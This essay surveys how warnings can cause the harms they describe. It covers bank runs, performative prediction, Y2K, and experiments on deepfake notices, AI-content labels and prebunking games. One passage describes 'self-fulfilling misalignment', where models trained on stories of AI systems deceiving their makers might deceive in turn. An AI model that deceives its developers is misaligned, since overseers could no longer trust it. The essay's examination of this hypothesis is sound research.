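# How Warnings About AI Risk Can Themselves Produce the Harms They Describe

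## How a warning can bring about what it warns of

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) range from news items and labels on videos to research papers and scenarios of catastrophe. People issue them to prevent harm, but readers' reactions to a warning can cause the harm it describes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,925 Americans a real clip from a 2002 debate in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. About half of the viewers saw a notice above the clip warning of deepfakes, computer-made videos in which people appear to say things they never said. Of those who saw the notice, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. The notice was accurate and did not refer to this clip, but it left more people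 mistaken about what a politician had said, which is the harm that people fear from deepfakes.

A self-fulfilling warning makes the harm it describes more likely or more severe than it would have been without the warning. This idea is much older than AI, as is the idea of a self-defeating warning, which leads people to prevent the harm and so makes whoever gave it look mistaken.

### Forecasts that change their own subject

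The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the queue ruins it, and the longer the queue grows, the more reason others have to join. Merton made up the bank, but the mechanism is real, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) described bank runs in the same terms. Merton observed that astronomers can predict the return of Halley's comet without disturbing its orbit, while a public prediction about people becomes part of their situation. He added that the prophet will afterwards cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote, he described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction prevents what it predicts.

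Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts behaviour that makes it true. This definition is too narrow for warnings about AI, because a warning that is true from the start, as the notice above the Romney clip was, can still make matters worse than they would have been without it.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could make an accurate public forecast in economics, because the forecast would change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that it was possible in principle. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election polls that sway voters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the argument in its simplest form. Let p be the published forecast of some quantity between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome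 once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, its graph crosses the unit square from left to right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree.

The proof requires that R have no jumps and stay within bounds. It shows that an accurate public forecast exists, but not how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that in a more general model of markets, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result for a different setting, where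 each person has a separate forecast. There, an algorithm that publishes forecasts, observes the outcomes and corrects itself can efficiently arrive at forecasts that match outcomes on average, even across many subgroups and even if R has jumps.

### A toy model

Whether it is good to publish an accurate forecast is a separate question. Suppose a harm has a 0.20 chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast p adds 0.3p to that chance because some readers react badly. The chance of harm is then 0.20 + 0.3p. Publishing a forecast of 0.20 raises the chance to 0.26, so the warning looks too mild. Revising the forecast to 0.26 raises the chance to 0.278, and revising it to 0.278 raises the chance to 0.283. The revisions converge where p = 0.20 + 0.3p, at about 0.286. That forecast matches the actual chance of harm, but publishing it has added 0.086 to that chance,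 three-tenths of the total. Checking the forecast only against events would not reveal this effect.

If readers instead take precautions, so that the harm is 0.20 − 0.3p, a forecast of 0.20 yields 0.14. The forecaster looks alarmist, even though the warning reduced the harm by 30%. A forecast of about 0.154 would come true, but it would do less good because it would frighten people less. Forecasts of 0.286 in the first case and 0.154 in the second would both be accurate, although the first raises the harm and the second lowers it, so nobody can judge a warning by whether it came true.

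Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every test of agreement with outcomes and still explain none of the variation in them, even though different forecasts would have led to more predictable outcomes. For example, publishing a forecast of even odds could make an event as unpredictable as a coin toss.

A forecaster in the second world might be tempted to exaggerate, since publishing a forecast of 0.50 would bring the harm down to 0.05. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call using a forecast to change the outcome "steering", and distinguish it from learning, which means describing the outcome well. But the 0.3 represents how strongly people respond, which depends on how much they believe the forecaster, and it would presumably shrink after a few forecasts of 0.50 were followed by outcomes of 0.05.

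Whether the sign is plus or minus depends largely on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, so a report of heavy traffic on one route tends to clear it. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Institutions can also change how people respond. Merton reported that an average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations each year in the years around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws. He credited the laws, though the economy was also recovering for much of that time. Depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to run, whatever the rumour. In the toy model, the insurance brings the 0.3 close to zero without stopping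 anyone from giving a warning.

### The year-2000 bug

The best-known candidate for a self-defeating warning is the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many machines could not tell 2000 from 1900, and in the late 1990s officials and consultants predicted failures in systems ranging from payrolls to lifts. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to as much as $500 billion. When the new year came, some Medicare payments were late, a few credit card companies double-billed customers, a spy satellite system was degraded, and there were other faults that engineers mostly fixed quickly.

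The Senate committee concluded that the effort had been justified. The economist Quiggin, who quotes the $500 billion figure in *The Y2K scare* (2005), concluded that it had prevented some minor problems but wasted most of the money. His main evidence is that Italy and many small firms everywhere fared about as well as Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion. Italy's official year-2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and the small firms had done almost nothing. Quiggin also thought the incentives favored spending on repairs. An official who pressed for repairs ran little risk, since people could always credit the repairs if New Year passed quietly.

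Defenders of the Y2K effort reply that the unprepared had help. Software makers issued patches worldwide, as The Conversation notes, so firms that ignored the warnings were still protected by work that other people's alarm had prompted. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reported that a much-quoted figure of £1.6 million for Italian government spending covered only the running costs of co-ordination. Its source was GartnerGroup, a consultancy that had issued its own year-2000 forecasts. Quiggin objects that the argument about patches is inconsistent with the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one.

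For devices with embedded chips, the evidence favours Quiggin. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem itself records that projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put the chips' failure rate at 2–3%, while analysis of tests in the last months of 1999 put it at 0.001%. Such tests are better evidence than the calm of 1 January, because they indicate what a chip would do if nobody repaired it. The question is still open for the large payment and record-keeping systems. Quiggin found that neither the Australian nor the American government followed its programme with a proper study of costs and benefits, so it remains unknown how much of the calm was due to the warnings.

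### Four routes from warning to harm

With AI, a warning can add to the harm through its audience, through would-be misusers, through AI systems themselves and through rival developers.

Warnings about fakes may make audiences lose trust in true material as well. Knowing that fakes exist doesn't help people identify them, and the easiest response is to believe less of everything. Researchers therefore separate discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, from response bias, a person's overall tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item. A warning that improves discrimination works as intended, but one that only shifts response bias produces general scepticism, so people reject some truths along with some fakes they would have believed. This scepticism helps anyone with something to hide. A politician facing an embarrassing recording can call it a deepfake, and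 the excuse should work better on a public that has heard a lot about deepfakes. Writers on the subject call this advantage the liar's dividend.

Other readers may want to do the harm. Someone with a motive but no plan can get the idea from a news report that criminals have begun to clone voices for fraud, even if the report does not explain how. A risk that arises from spreading true information is called an information hazard. It is an attention hazard when publicity merely points people to a danger they could have found but had not considered. The same report reaches banks, police forces and software firms. Whether it does more harm than good depends on who knew less beforehand and who can act sooner. If criminals already use a method and their targets have never heard of it, publicity mostly helps the targets.

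A third group of readers is unique to AI, and understanding how it could matter requires knowing how developers make a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a program runs it over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text appropriately, whether a recipe, a court judgment or a story about a computer that will not let anyone switch it off. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good conversations, and then on its own answers, making those that people or automatic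 graders score highly more probable, until it behaves like a helpful assistant.

Warnings about AI are part of the text used in pretraining. If thousands of articles and stories describe AI systems that deceive their makers, a model learns a detailed pattern of how AI systems behave, and post-training then trains the model to act as an AI system. Some researchers suspect that behaviour from the stories carries over. They call the result self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend. Some call the wider idea hyperstition. This effect is plausible, but so is the opposite. Post-training may overwrite the pattern, and texts about deceitful machines usually also explain what is wrong with deceit. Argument alone cannot settle the question, but researchers can train models and test how they behave.

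Warnings can also encourage rivals to race. Saying that a technology could give its owner decisive power warns the public, but it also gives anyone who wants such power, or fears a competitor that does, a reason to pursue it. Merton described this pattern in two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. In an AI race, each developer would likewise hurry, and perhaps skimp on safety, because it expected the others to hurry. But a warning is to blame only if it changed what somebody expected or wanted. A government that had already decided to build as fast as it could would have done so without the warning.

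### The comparison with silence

Showing that a warning did harm by any of these routes requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, including the harm it prevented. If a report gives ten fraudsters an idea but also prompts a bank to close a gap that a hundred others were about to use, it has done more good than harm, even though all ten could truthfully say it inspired them.

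The Romney experiment makes a version of this comparison, because viewers were randomly assigned to see the notice or not. But it used a real clip, so it could only show a warning's harm. To test whether warnings help people catch fakes, Ternovski and colleagues needed a separate experiment that included an actual deepfake. Viewers who saw no notice were also already surrounded by warnings in the news. A search of five popular American news sites in March 2021 returned 11,700 results for "deepfake", many of them false hits, and 62.5% of the results contained words such as "threat" or "danger". Some of the 24.2% who took a real clip for a fake may have done so because of earlier warnings, so the experiment measures the effect of one additional warning. That is often the right measure for an author deciding whether to publish, since one person's silence won't stop others from talking, but it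 is a poor guide to the total effect of years of public alarm.

Theory, such as the argument about the curve and the diagonal, can show that an effect is possible and under what conditions, but not how large it is in practice. Randomised experiments on people measure the size of an effect and can establish its cause, but usually only over a few minutes. Ternovski and colleagues, for example, placed their notice directly above the clip and did not establish how quickly its effect would fade. Field trials follow people in their ordinary surroundings, so the results are more relevant to daily life, but the outcomes are much harder to observe.

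Researchers can train two copies of a language model, one on text that includes the warnings and one on text that leaves them out. This is about as close as anyone can get to seeing what happens without the warnings, and no study of a society can match it. But results from a small model, or from an unusually heavy dose of such text, may not hold for the models that companies sell. When a released model misbehaves, its developer can search the training data for a cause, but there is seldom a second copy that never saw the suspect text, so the diagnosis remains an inference. Counts of attacks before and after publicity measure harm in the real world, but they cannot by themselves separate the effect of the publicity from that of the event that prompted it. Case histories sometimes include a motive, even an attacker's statement that a particular warning supplied the idea. They give no rate,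 however, and they miss most of the warnings that worked, because an attack that never took place leaves very little to record.

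## Survey experiments on warnings about deepfakes and false news

For their experiment with an actual deepfake, Ternovski and colleagues hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They made a deepfake of the speech by laying a computer-generated face over the footage. They randomly divided 1,396 Americans into four roughly equal groups, which saw either the real speech or the deepfake, with or without the notice from the Romney experiment above the clip. At the end, viewers rated how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

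The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 points among people who watched the deepfake, from −0.4 to 0.1, and by 0.73 points among those who watched the real speech. It therefore raised ratings for both videos without helping viewers tell them apart. The increase was larger for the real speech, the opposite of what a helpful notice would produce, though the difference could be due to chance. Viewers who saw no notice could not tell the versions apart either. More people dropped out of the group that saw the real speech without a notice (4.9%, against 1.8% in the other groups combined), so the researchers repeated the comparison assuming the worst possible answers from the missing people. Both increases remained.

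The notice also changed what people believed about Romney. Minutes after hearing him promise to protect women's access to abortion, warned viewers were 14.1 percentage points less likely than unwarned viewers to mark "true" when asked whether he had ever supported it. When viewers listed facts about Romney in their own words, the share who called him pro-choice fell by a smaller 3.1 points.

### What a verdict of "fake" is worth

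Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, give the probability that a video really is fake when a viewer calls it fake as hf / (hf + a(1 − f)), where f is the share of videos that are fake, h is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and a is the share of real videos that the viewer calls fake. If h and a are equal, this reduces to f, so the viewer's verdict gives no information about whether the video is fake.

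In the 2020 results, the notice raised the share of viewers who agreed that the essential-oils deepfake was fake from 24.2% to 35.4%. The share who agreed that the real Romney clip was fake rose almost as much, from 24.2% to 34.6%. The clips and viewers were different, so combining these figures gives only an illustration. Suppose both pairs of figures held for a person who watches 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake. The warning would lead that person to catch about six more fakes and reject about 99 more real videos. The person's "fake" verdicts would be right 5% of the time without the warning and 5.1% with it.

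Lewis and colleagues ran experiments for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, with 1,093 people in the UK. Participants watched five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. In one group all five were genuine, and in another the fourth was a skilful deepfake by a visual-effects artist. Neither of these groups received a warning. Afterwards, 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake, so the deepfake made no detectable difference.

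A further group watched the set with the deepfake after being told that at least one of the five videos was fake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, close to the 20% expected from naming one video at random. But this figure understates their ability, because nearly half of the group named more than one video, wrongly including at least one genuine video, and so could not count as correct. Of those who named a single video, about two in five were right, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing.

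The Independent reported that 20% of warned participants identified the deepfake, compared with 10% of unwarned participants. This difference may not show a benefit of warning, because the groups answered different questions. The researchers asked unwarned viewers only whether anything seemed odd, but told warned viewers that there was a fake and asked them to find it. People who know there is a fake will name more videos, and some of those will be the right one. The experiment also had no group that received the warning and then watched only genuine videos, which would have shown how often such a warning leads people to mistake genuine videos for fakes.

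### General warnings about false news

Ternovski and colleagues point out that earlier research on written news had found a similar problem. In an experiment with news headlines, a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tagging particular headlines as "Disputed" or "Rated false" lowered belief in those headlines without changing belief in untagged ones, and "Rated false" had the larger effect. All of these effects were fairly small.

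Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, tested a longer warning, written as a news article. In January 2022, some of their 1,305 American participants read this warning, which said that misinformation was everywhere and threatened the information environment. Others read a false article that either denied that people cause climate change or claimed that a corrupt elite controls the media, and some of them then read a fact-check of it. A control group read about the restoration of a painting. Everyone then rated the credibility of four true headlines on a scale from 0 to 100.

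People who had read either the warning or the false article found the true headlines less credible than the control group did, so the warning did the same kind of damage as the false news it warned about. Reading the false article together with its correction made no significant difference, perhaps because the correction told readers which claim to reject and so did not make them suspicious of everything else. The experiment included no false headlines, so it could not show whether the warning also had a benefit.

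Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, measured how such interventions affect belief in both true and false statements. In late 2022 they showed two Facebook-style posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage about misinformation, while a control group got none of these. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

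In the American sample, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in the false statements by 0.14 points and in the true ones by 0.13. Both shifts were small, a little under a fifth of the usual spread of answers, and because they were nearly equal, readers became no better at telling true from false. Fact-checks did help the American participants tell them apart, lowering belief in the false statements by 0.35 to 0.37 points. The version that focused on the claim rather than on the politician who made it did not significantly lower belief in the true statements. Polish participants who read the ordinary news coverage became worse at telling true from false, because they believed the true statements less and the false ones about as much as before. In Hong Kong no effect was statistically significant, though most were in the same direction. The sample there was younger, and Hoes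 and colleagues suggest that its members may have had more practice with corrections.

Even equal shifts in belief may do net harm, because people see far more true news than false. Van der Meer and colleagues cite estimates that false information makes up less than 1% of the news people read and watch. For a reader who sees 99 true items and one false one, the American figures for news coverage imply that belief in the true items falls by about 12 points in total, and belief in the false one by 0.14 points. This calculation treats every item as equally important, but believing one false claim about a vaccine could do more harm than doubting a dozen accurate reports about a budget. Still, it shows that a general warning does more good than harm only if the falsehoods are very harmful or fairly numerous.

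### Does it help to say what to trust?

If suspicion spreads because a warning exaggerates the danger, a more balanced message should do less damage. Van der Meer and colleagues gave one group a public-service announcement explaining that misinformation can be serious but is relatively rare, and that it should not make people distrust all news. Readers of this message rated true headlines as more credible than readers of the alarming article did. Their ratings were about the same as those of the control group, which read an article about a painting.

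Hoes and colleagues had less success with the same idea. News coverage that included the point that misinformation is not widespread lowered American participants' belief in true statements by 0.13 points, as much as coverage without it. Tips for spotting political bias in the news, which Hoes and colleagues had hoped would replace tips for spotting fakes, lowered belief in true statements by 0.10 points and did not reduce belief in false ones. These failures are hard to interpret. More than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had taken in what they read, and although the effect did not differ among those who passed, the messages themselves differed only slightly.

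Advice on what to look for may be more useful than advice on how worried to be. In an experiment reported in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips about particular visual flaws helped people identify AI-made images without making them more suspicious of authentic ones. Other media-literacy tips had increased suspicion, and the paper attributes the better result partly to its choice of flaws that reliably give fakes away. However, such tips stop working once image generators no longer make those mistakes.

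### Warnings about one particular video

A warning can also be about a single item, in which case it may be right or wrong. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) compared general and specific warnings. In its largest experiment, planned in April 2023, 275 Americans watched what looked like a secret recording of a local official in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance and others saw a version with a different face swapped in. Before the video, viewers read either no warning, a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", or a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The specific warning was therefore false for half of the people who read it. Afterwards, viewers rated whether the official was guilty and whether the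 video was fake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes).

| Warning | Is the video fake? (real video) | Is the video fake? (deepfake) | Is Carter guilty? (real video) | Is Carter guilty? (deepfake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.27 | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| General | −0.18 | 0.18 | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| Specific | 0.97 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.62 |

The general warning did not make viewers more likely to call either video a deepfake. This conflicts with the results from 2020, and the small groups, of 34 to 48 people each, do not fully explain why. For the real video, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.82 standard deviations to a rise of 0.07. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.) Ternovski and colleagues had found rises of 0.5 and 0.2 for their two real videos, both outside that range. The wording was similar, since both warnings explained what deepfakes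 are. Perhaps more viewers already knew this by 2023, so they learned less from the warning.

The answers about guilt are less reassuring, because viewers who saw the general warning were less sure that Carter had taken a bribe, even when the recording was real. They seem to have given the confession less weight without calling it fake. The fall was about twice as large for the deepfake (1.41 points) as for the real video (0.69), which would mean that the warning did some good, but with so few people the difference may be due to chance. An experiment that measures only whether viewers think a video is fake can evidently miss part of a warning's effect.

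Specific warnings had much clearer effects, even when they were false. Viewers who were wrongly told that the real video was a deepfake rated it 0.97 for fakeness, compared with 0.33 for those who read nothing. Viewers who read the same warning before seeing the actual deepfake rated it 1.88, while those who read nothing rated the two versions almost the same. A specific warning seems to have made viewers examine the footage rather than simply trust the warning, and this helped them tell the real video from the fake.

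Clark and Lewandowsky found stronger signs of this in a later experiment, planned in September 2024, with 223 people in the UK. They used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, in a real version and one they generated entirely with AI. A false warning barely changed how viewers rated the real version (−0.39, compared with −0.60 without a warning), but viewers who received the same warning before the AI version rated it 0.76. False accusations against real footage may therefore be less convincing than true ones against fakes, at least when viewers can watch a full two minutes and have a reason to look closely.

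Even a true warning did not eliminate the influence of a deepfaked confession. Another group saw the bar scene with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words and rated Carter's guilt at −0.29. Viewers warned beforehand that the video was a deepfake still rated it at 0.62. By that comparison, the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky note another possible explanation, which is that the official was fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

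*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a larger test, with about 1,000 people in its second experiment. A warning about a deepfake of an alleged witness strongly increased the belief that the video was fake, explaining about 18% of the variation in answers that other factors did not explain. The warning also made people rate the video as less reliable, but this effect was smaller, at about 6%. The reduction was greater when the researchers had presented the witness as highly credible. Because the video was a deepfake, these results show the benefit of a warning but not the harm it would do to a genuine witness.

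Mistaken warnings can also weaken the effect of accurate information that people have already read. In an online experiment in April 2017, 434 Americans watched four minutes of speeches in the House of Representatives and then read a news article about them. Those who read an entirely accurate article answered 72–76% of questions about the speeches correctly, compared with 59% for those whose article gave no details. Others read the accurate article and then saw a false warning that some of it was wrong. They scored 68–70%, still higher than those whose article gave no details. Psychologists call this drop in accuracy after a false warning the tainted truth effect. It was modest here, and only one of the three comparisons designed to detect it was statistically significant.

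### Labels on AI-made content

A label that identifies something as AI-made is a specific warning that can mislead even when it is accurate. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true and half false. People had written half of the headlines each participant saw, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the text of the articles. In some groups, the researchers labelled all or some of the AI-written headlines "Generated by Artificial Intelligence". In one group, they also labelled human-written headlines this way, as a platform with imperfect detection software would. Half of the participants judged each headline's accuracy, and the others rated their willingness to share it.

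The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or ChatGPT had written it. Another group saw a "False" label on the false headlines only, which lowered ratings by 9.33 points. Readers therefore marked down true news for carrying the AI label, although they did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". They did not object to the text itself, since without labels people rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

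Altay and Gilardi then ran an experiment with about 3,000 more people to find out why the label reduced belief. They told some participants that the label meant AI had only polished the text, others that AI had written a first draft, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label reduced belief only among people given the last definition or no definition. Readers apparently assume that an unexplained label means no human was involved. A better label could correct that assumption, so this harm is easier to avoid than most of the others in this field.

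Labels on images known to mislead are meant to lower belief in them. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) studied 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Some labels described how the image was made, for example that it "was generated using artificial intelligence". Others included a warning that it "could mislead people", and some did both.

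Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the earlier experiment, "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the later one, a label that combined "AI-generated" with "misleading" reduced it by 0.34. Labels in general slightly reduced people's stated willingness to share the post, but the plain "AI-generated" label had no measurable effect on it. However, "AI-generated" was the best label for explaining how the image had been made, which most platforms say is the purpose of their labels.

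Since every image in these experiments was misleading, any loss of belief counted as a success. On a real platform the same label would also go on harmless pictures and accurate news, where Altay and Gilardi found that it reduces belief for no benefit. They recommend labelling false content as false. That requires somebody to check each item, whereas software can attach an AI label automatically, which is probably why platforms prefer AI labels. Wittenberg and colleagues also warn that people may assume an unlabelled image is authentic. If so, labelling only some fakes would make the rest more convincing.

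A label may also have no effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans who read arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average, and it made no difference whether the label credited AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. Labels do matter for images and news headlines, perhaps because believing those means accepting that something happened, whereas an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

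### How far the results reach

Nearly all of these experiments show participants one warning and question them within minutes. The main exception is a follow-up by Hoes and colleagues, who questioned their American participants again a week later and found that every effect had disappeared, including the useful ones. This weakens the case that a single alarming article does lasting damage, but it provides little evidence about people who see such articles every week. Each new article might renew the effect, or repetition might weaken it.

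Survey participants are also likely to be more attentive than people browsing online, because they are paid to look at one video and most researchers discard the answers of those who do not concentrate. In online experiments for *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva imitated ordinary browsing by making fakes rare, clips short, picture quality low or viewers distracted, and each change made people worse at detecting deepfakes. Distracted people also overlook warnings, and even with a single post on the screen, some participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues said they had not noticed the label. Warnings may well give less protection and cause less unwanted suspicion outside a survey. Researchers also measure stated beliefs or intentions in these experiments, and a person who tells them that a clip is probably fake may still repeat what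 the politician said in it.

The early experiments were run when few people had seen a convincing deepfake. Only 36% of the control group in Lewis and colleagues' study had heard of deepfakes. Fakes are now much easier to make and harder to spot. When the British consumer organisation Which? (2026) asked members of the public to tell real videos from deepfakes, 70% made at least one mistake.

A general warning would be more useful if fakes were more common, even if people reacted to it exactly as they did in 2020. In the example of 1,000 videos, the warning led a viewer to catch about six more fakes but also to reject 99 more real videos. If 500 of the 1,000 were fake, a viewer who reacted the same way would catch 56 more fakes and reject 52 more real videos. A person who mostly watches established news channels is presumably still close to the first case, while someone who scrolls through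 anonymous clips during an election campaign may be nearer the second.

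## Trials of training people to spot manipulation

Psychologists have tried to improve on general warnings by teaching people how manipulation works before they encounter it. They call this psychological inoculation, or prebunking. (Inoculation prompting, a way of training language models, is unrelated apart from the metaphor in its name.) The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He argued that a weakened attack on a belief would prompt people to prepare for a stronger one, as a weakened virus prompts the body to make antibodies. Later researchers applied the idea to political attack advertisements and to peer pressure to smoke.

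*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020) describes an inoculation as having two parts, a forewarning that somebody may try to mislead you and a refutation of the misleading argument before you hear it. In one study, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation they were about to see. This partly protected them against it.

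Refuting falsehoods one at a time is slow, so newer versions teach techniques that many falsehoods share. The best known is Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation, tries to gain followers without losing all credibility, and earns badges for six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 supported by the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization, covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. Short online videos each explain one technique, such as the false dichotomy, and give an example. The press took up the medical metaphor. Boston Review's essay on van der Linden's book *Foolproof* quotes CNN reporting that researchers had created a "vaccine" for fake news.

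In most trials of the games, participants rate true and false news items for reliability or manipulativeness on a seven-point scale, play the game, and then rate items again. A control group usually plays Tetris or does nothing between the two ratings.

### Skill and suspicion

People may rate false items lower after the game because they have become better at telling them from true ones (discrimination), or only because they now rate all items lower (a shift in response bias). Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. An operator could always catch more aircraft by accepting more false alarms.

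Suppose each news item gives a reader some impression of how fake it is, and the reader answers "fake" when that impression passes a threshold. Fakes seem faker than real items on average, but some real items seem faker than some fakes. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions of real items and of fakes form two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks in standard deviations, written d′, measures discrimination. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reader can only guess.

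For a reader with d′ = 1.5, if the curve for real items peaks at 0, the curve for fakes peaks at 1.5. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the peaks, at 0.75. The reader then catches 77% of fakes, because 77% of a normal curve lies above a point 0.75 standard deviations below its peak. By symmetry, the reader also rejects 23% of real items. If a warning makes the reader more suspicious and lowers the threshold to 0.25, the reader catches 89% of fakes but rejects 40% of real items. The curves have not moved, so the reader is no better at telling real from fake. Researchers who tested only fakes would see the catch rate rise and might conclude that the warning had worked.

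Researchers can calculate both quantities from people's answers. Let h be the share of fakes that a reader calls fake, and a the share of real items that the reader calls fake. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, with z(0.5) = 0. Then d′ = z(h) − z(a), and the bias towards answering "fake" is c = (z(h) + z(a)) / 2. Before the warning, z(h) is 0.75 and z(a) is −0.75, so d′ is 1.5 and c is 0. After the warning, z(h) is 1.25 and z(a) is −0.25, so d′ is still 1.5 but c has risen to 0.5.

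As with the deepfake notices, the value of the extra suspicion depends on how common fakes are. These are the errors the reader would make on 1,000 items (each figure is rounded separately):

| Share of items that are fake | Threshold | Fakes believed | Real items rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Neutral | 11 | 215 | 227 |
| 5% | After the warning | 5 | 381 | 387 |
| 70% | Neutral | 159 | 68 | 227 |
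| 70% | After the warning | 74 | 120 | 194 |

When 5% of 1,000 items are fake, the warning leads the reader to catch about 6 more fakes and reject about 166 more real items. A reader who believed everything would make only 50 errors in this case, fewer than with either threshold. When 70% are fake, the warning leads the reader to catch about 85 more fakes and reject about 52 more real items, so total errors fall. The warning leaves total errors unchanged when about 59% of items are fake.

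These totals treat all errors as equally bad. If 5% of items are fake, the stricter threshold is still worth adopting when believing a fake does more than about 27 times as much harm as rejecting a real item. That could easily be true of phone calls asking an accountant to transfer money, since checking a genuine request takes a few minutes and acting on a fraudulent one could cost a large sum. It is much less likely for ordinary news.

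People already lean towards doubt when surveyed about news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A warning that only adds suspicion would therefore tend to increase the more common error, which is doubting true news. Ordinary readers may be more trusting than these participants, though, because being asked whether something is true can make a person suspicious.

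### How average ratings can mislead

Some early trials reported only how people rated false items. In one test of the videos, participants read a statement that used a manipulative technique and picked the technique from a list. Those who had watched the video did better, but the test included no honest statements, so nobody could tell whether the viewers would also see manipulation where there was none.

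Other trials did include true items, and usually compared average ratings. If ratings fell further for false items than for true ones, researchers took this as better discernment. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) explain in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that it may not be, because a rating depends partly on how someone uses the scale. When Higham moved from a Canadian university to a British one, he had to lower his average essay mark from about 70% to about 62% to match local practice, although he thought no less of the essays.

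Higham and his co-authors modelled people who rate items from 1 to 7 and whose ability to tell true items from false ones never changes. In the starting case, true items averaged 4.50 and false ones 3.50, a difference of 1.00. When the raters became more sceptical, the averages fell to 2.75 and 1.56, but the difference still grew to 1.18. When the raters were neutral but gave mostly 1s and 7s, the difference grew to 2.18.

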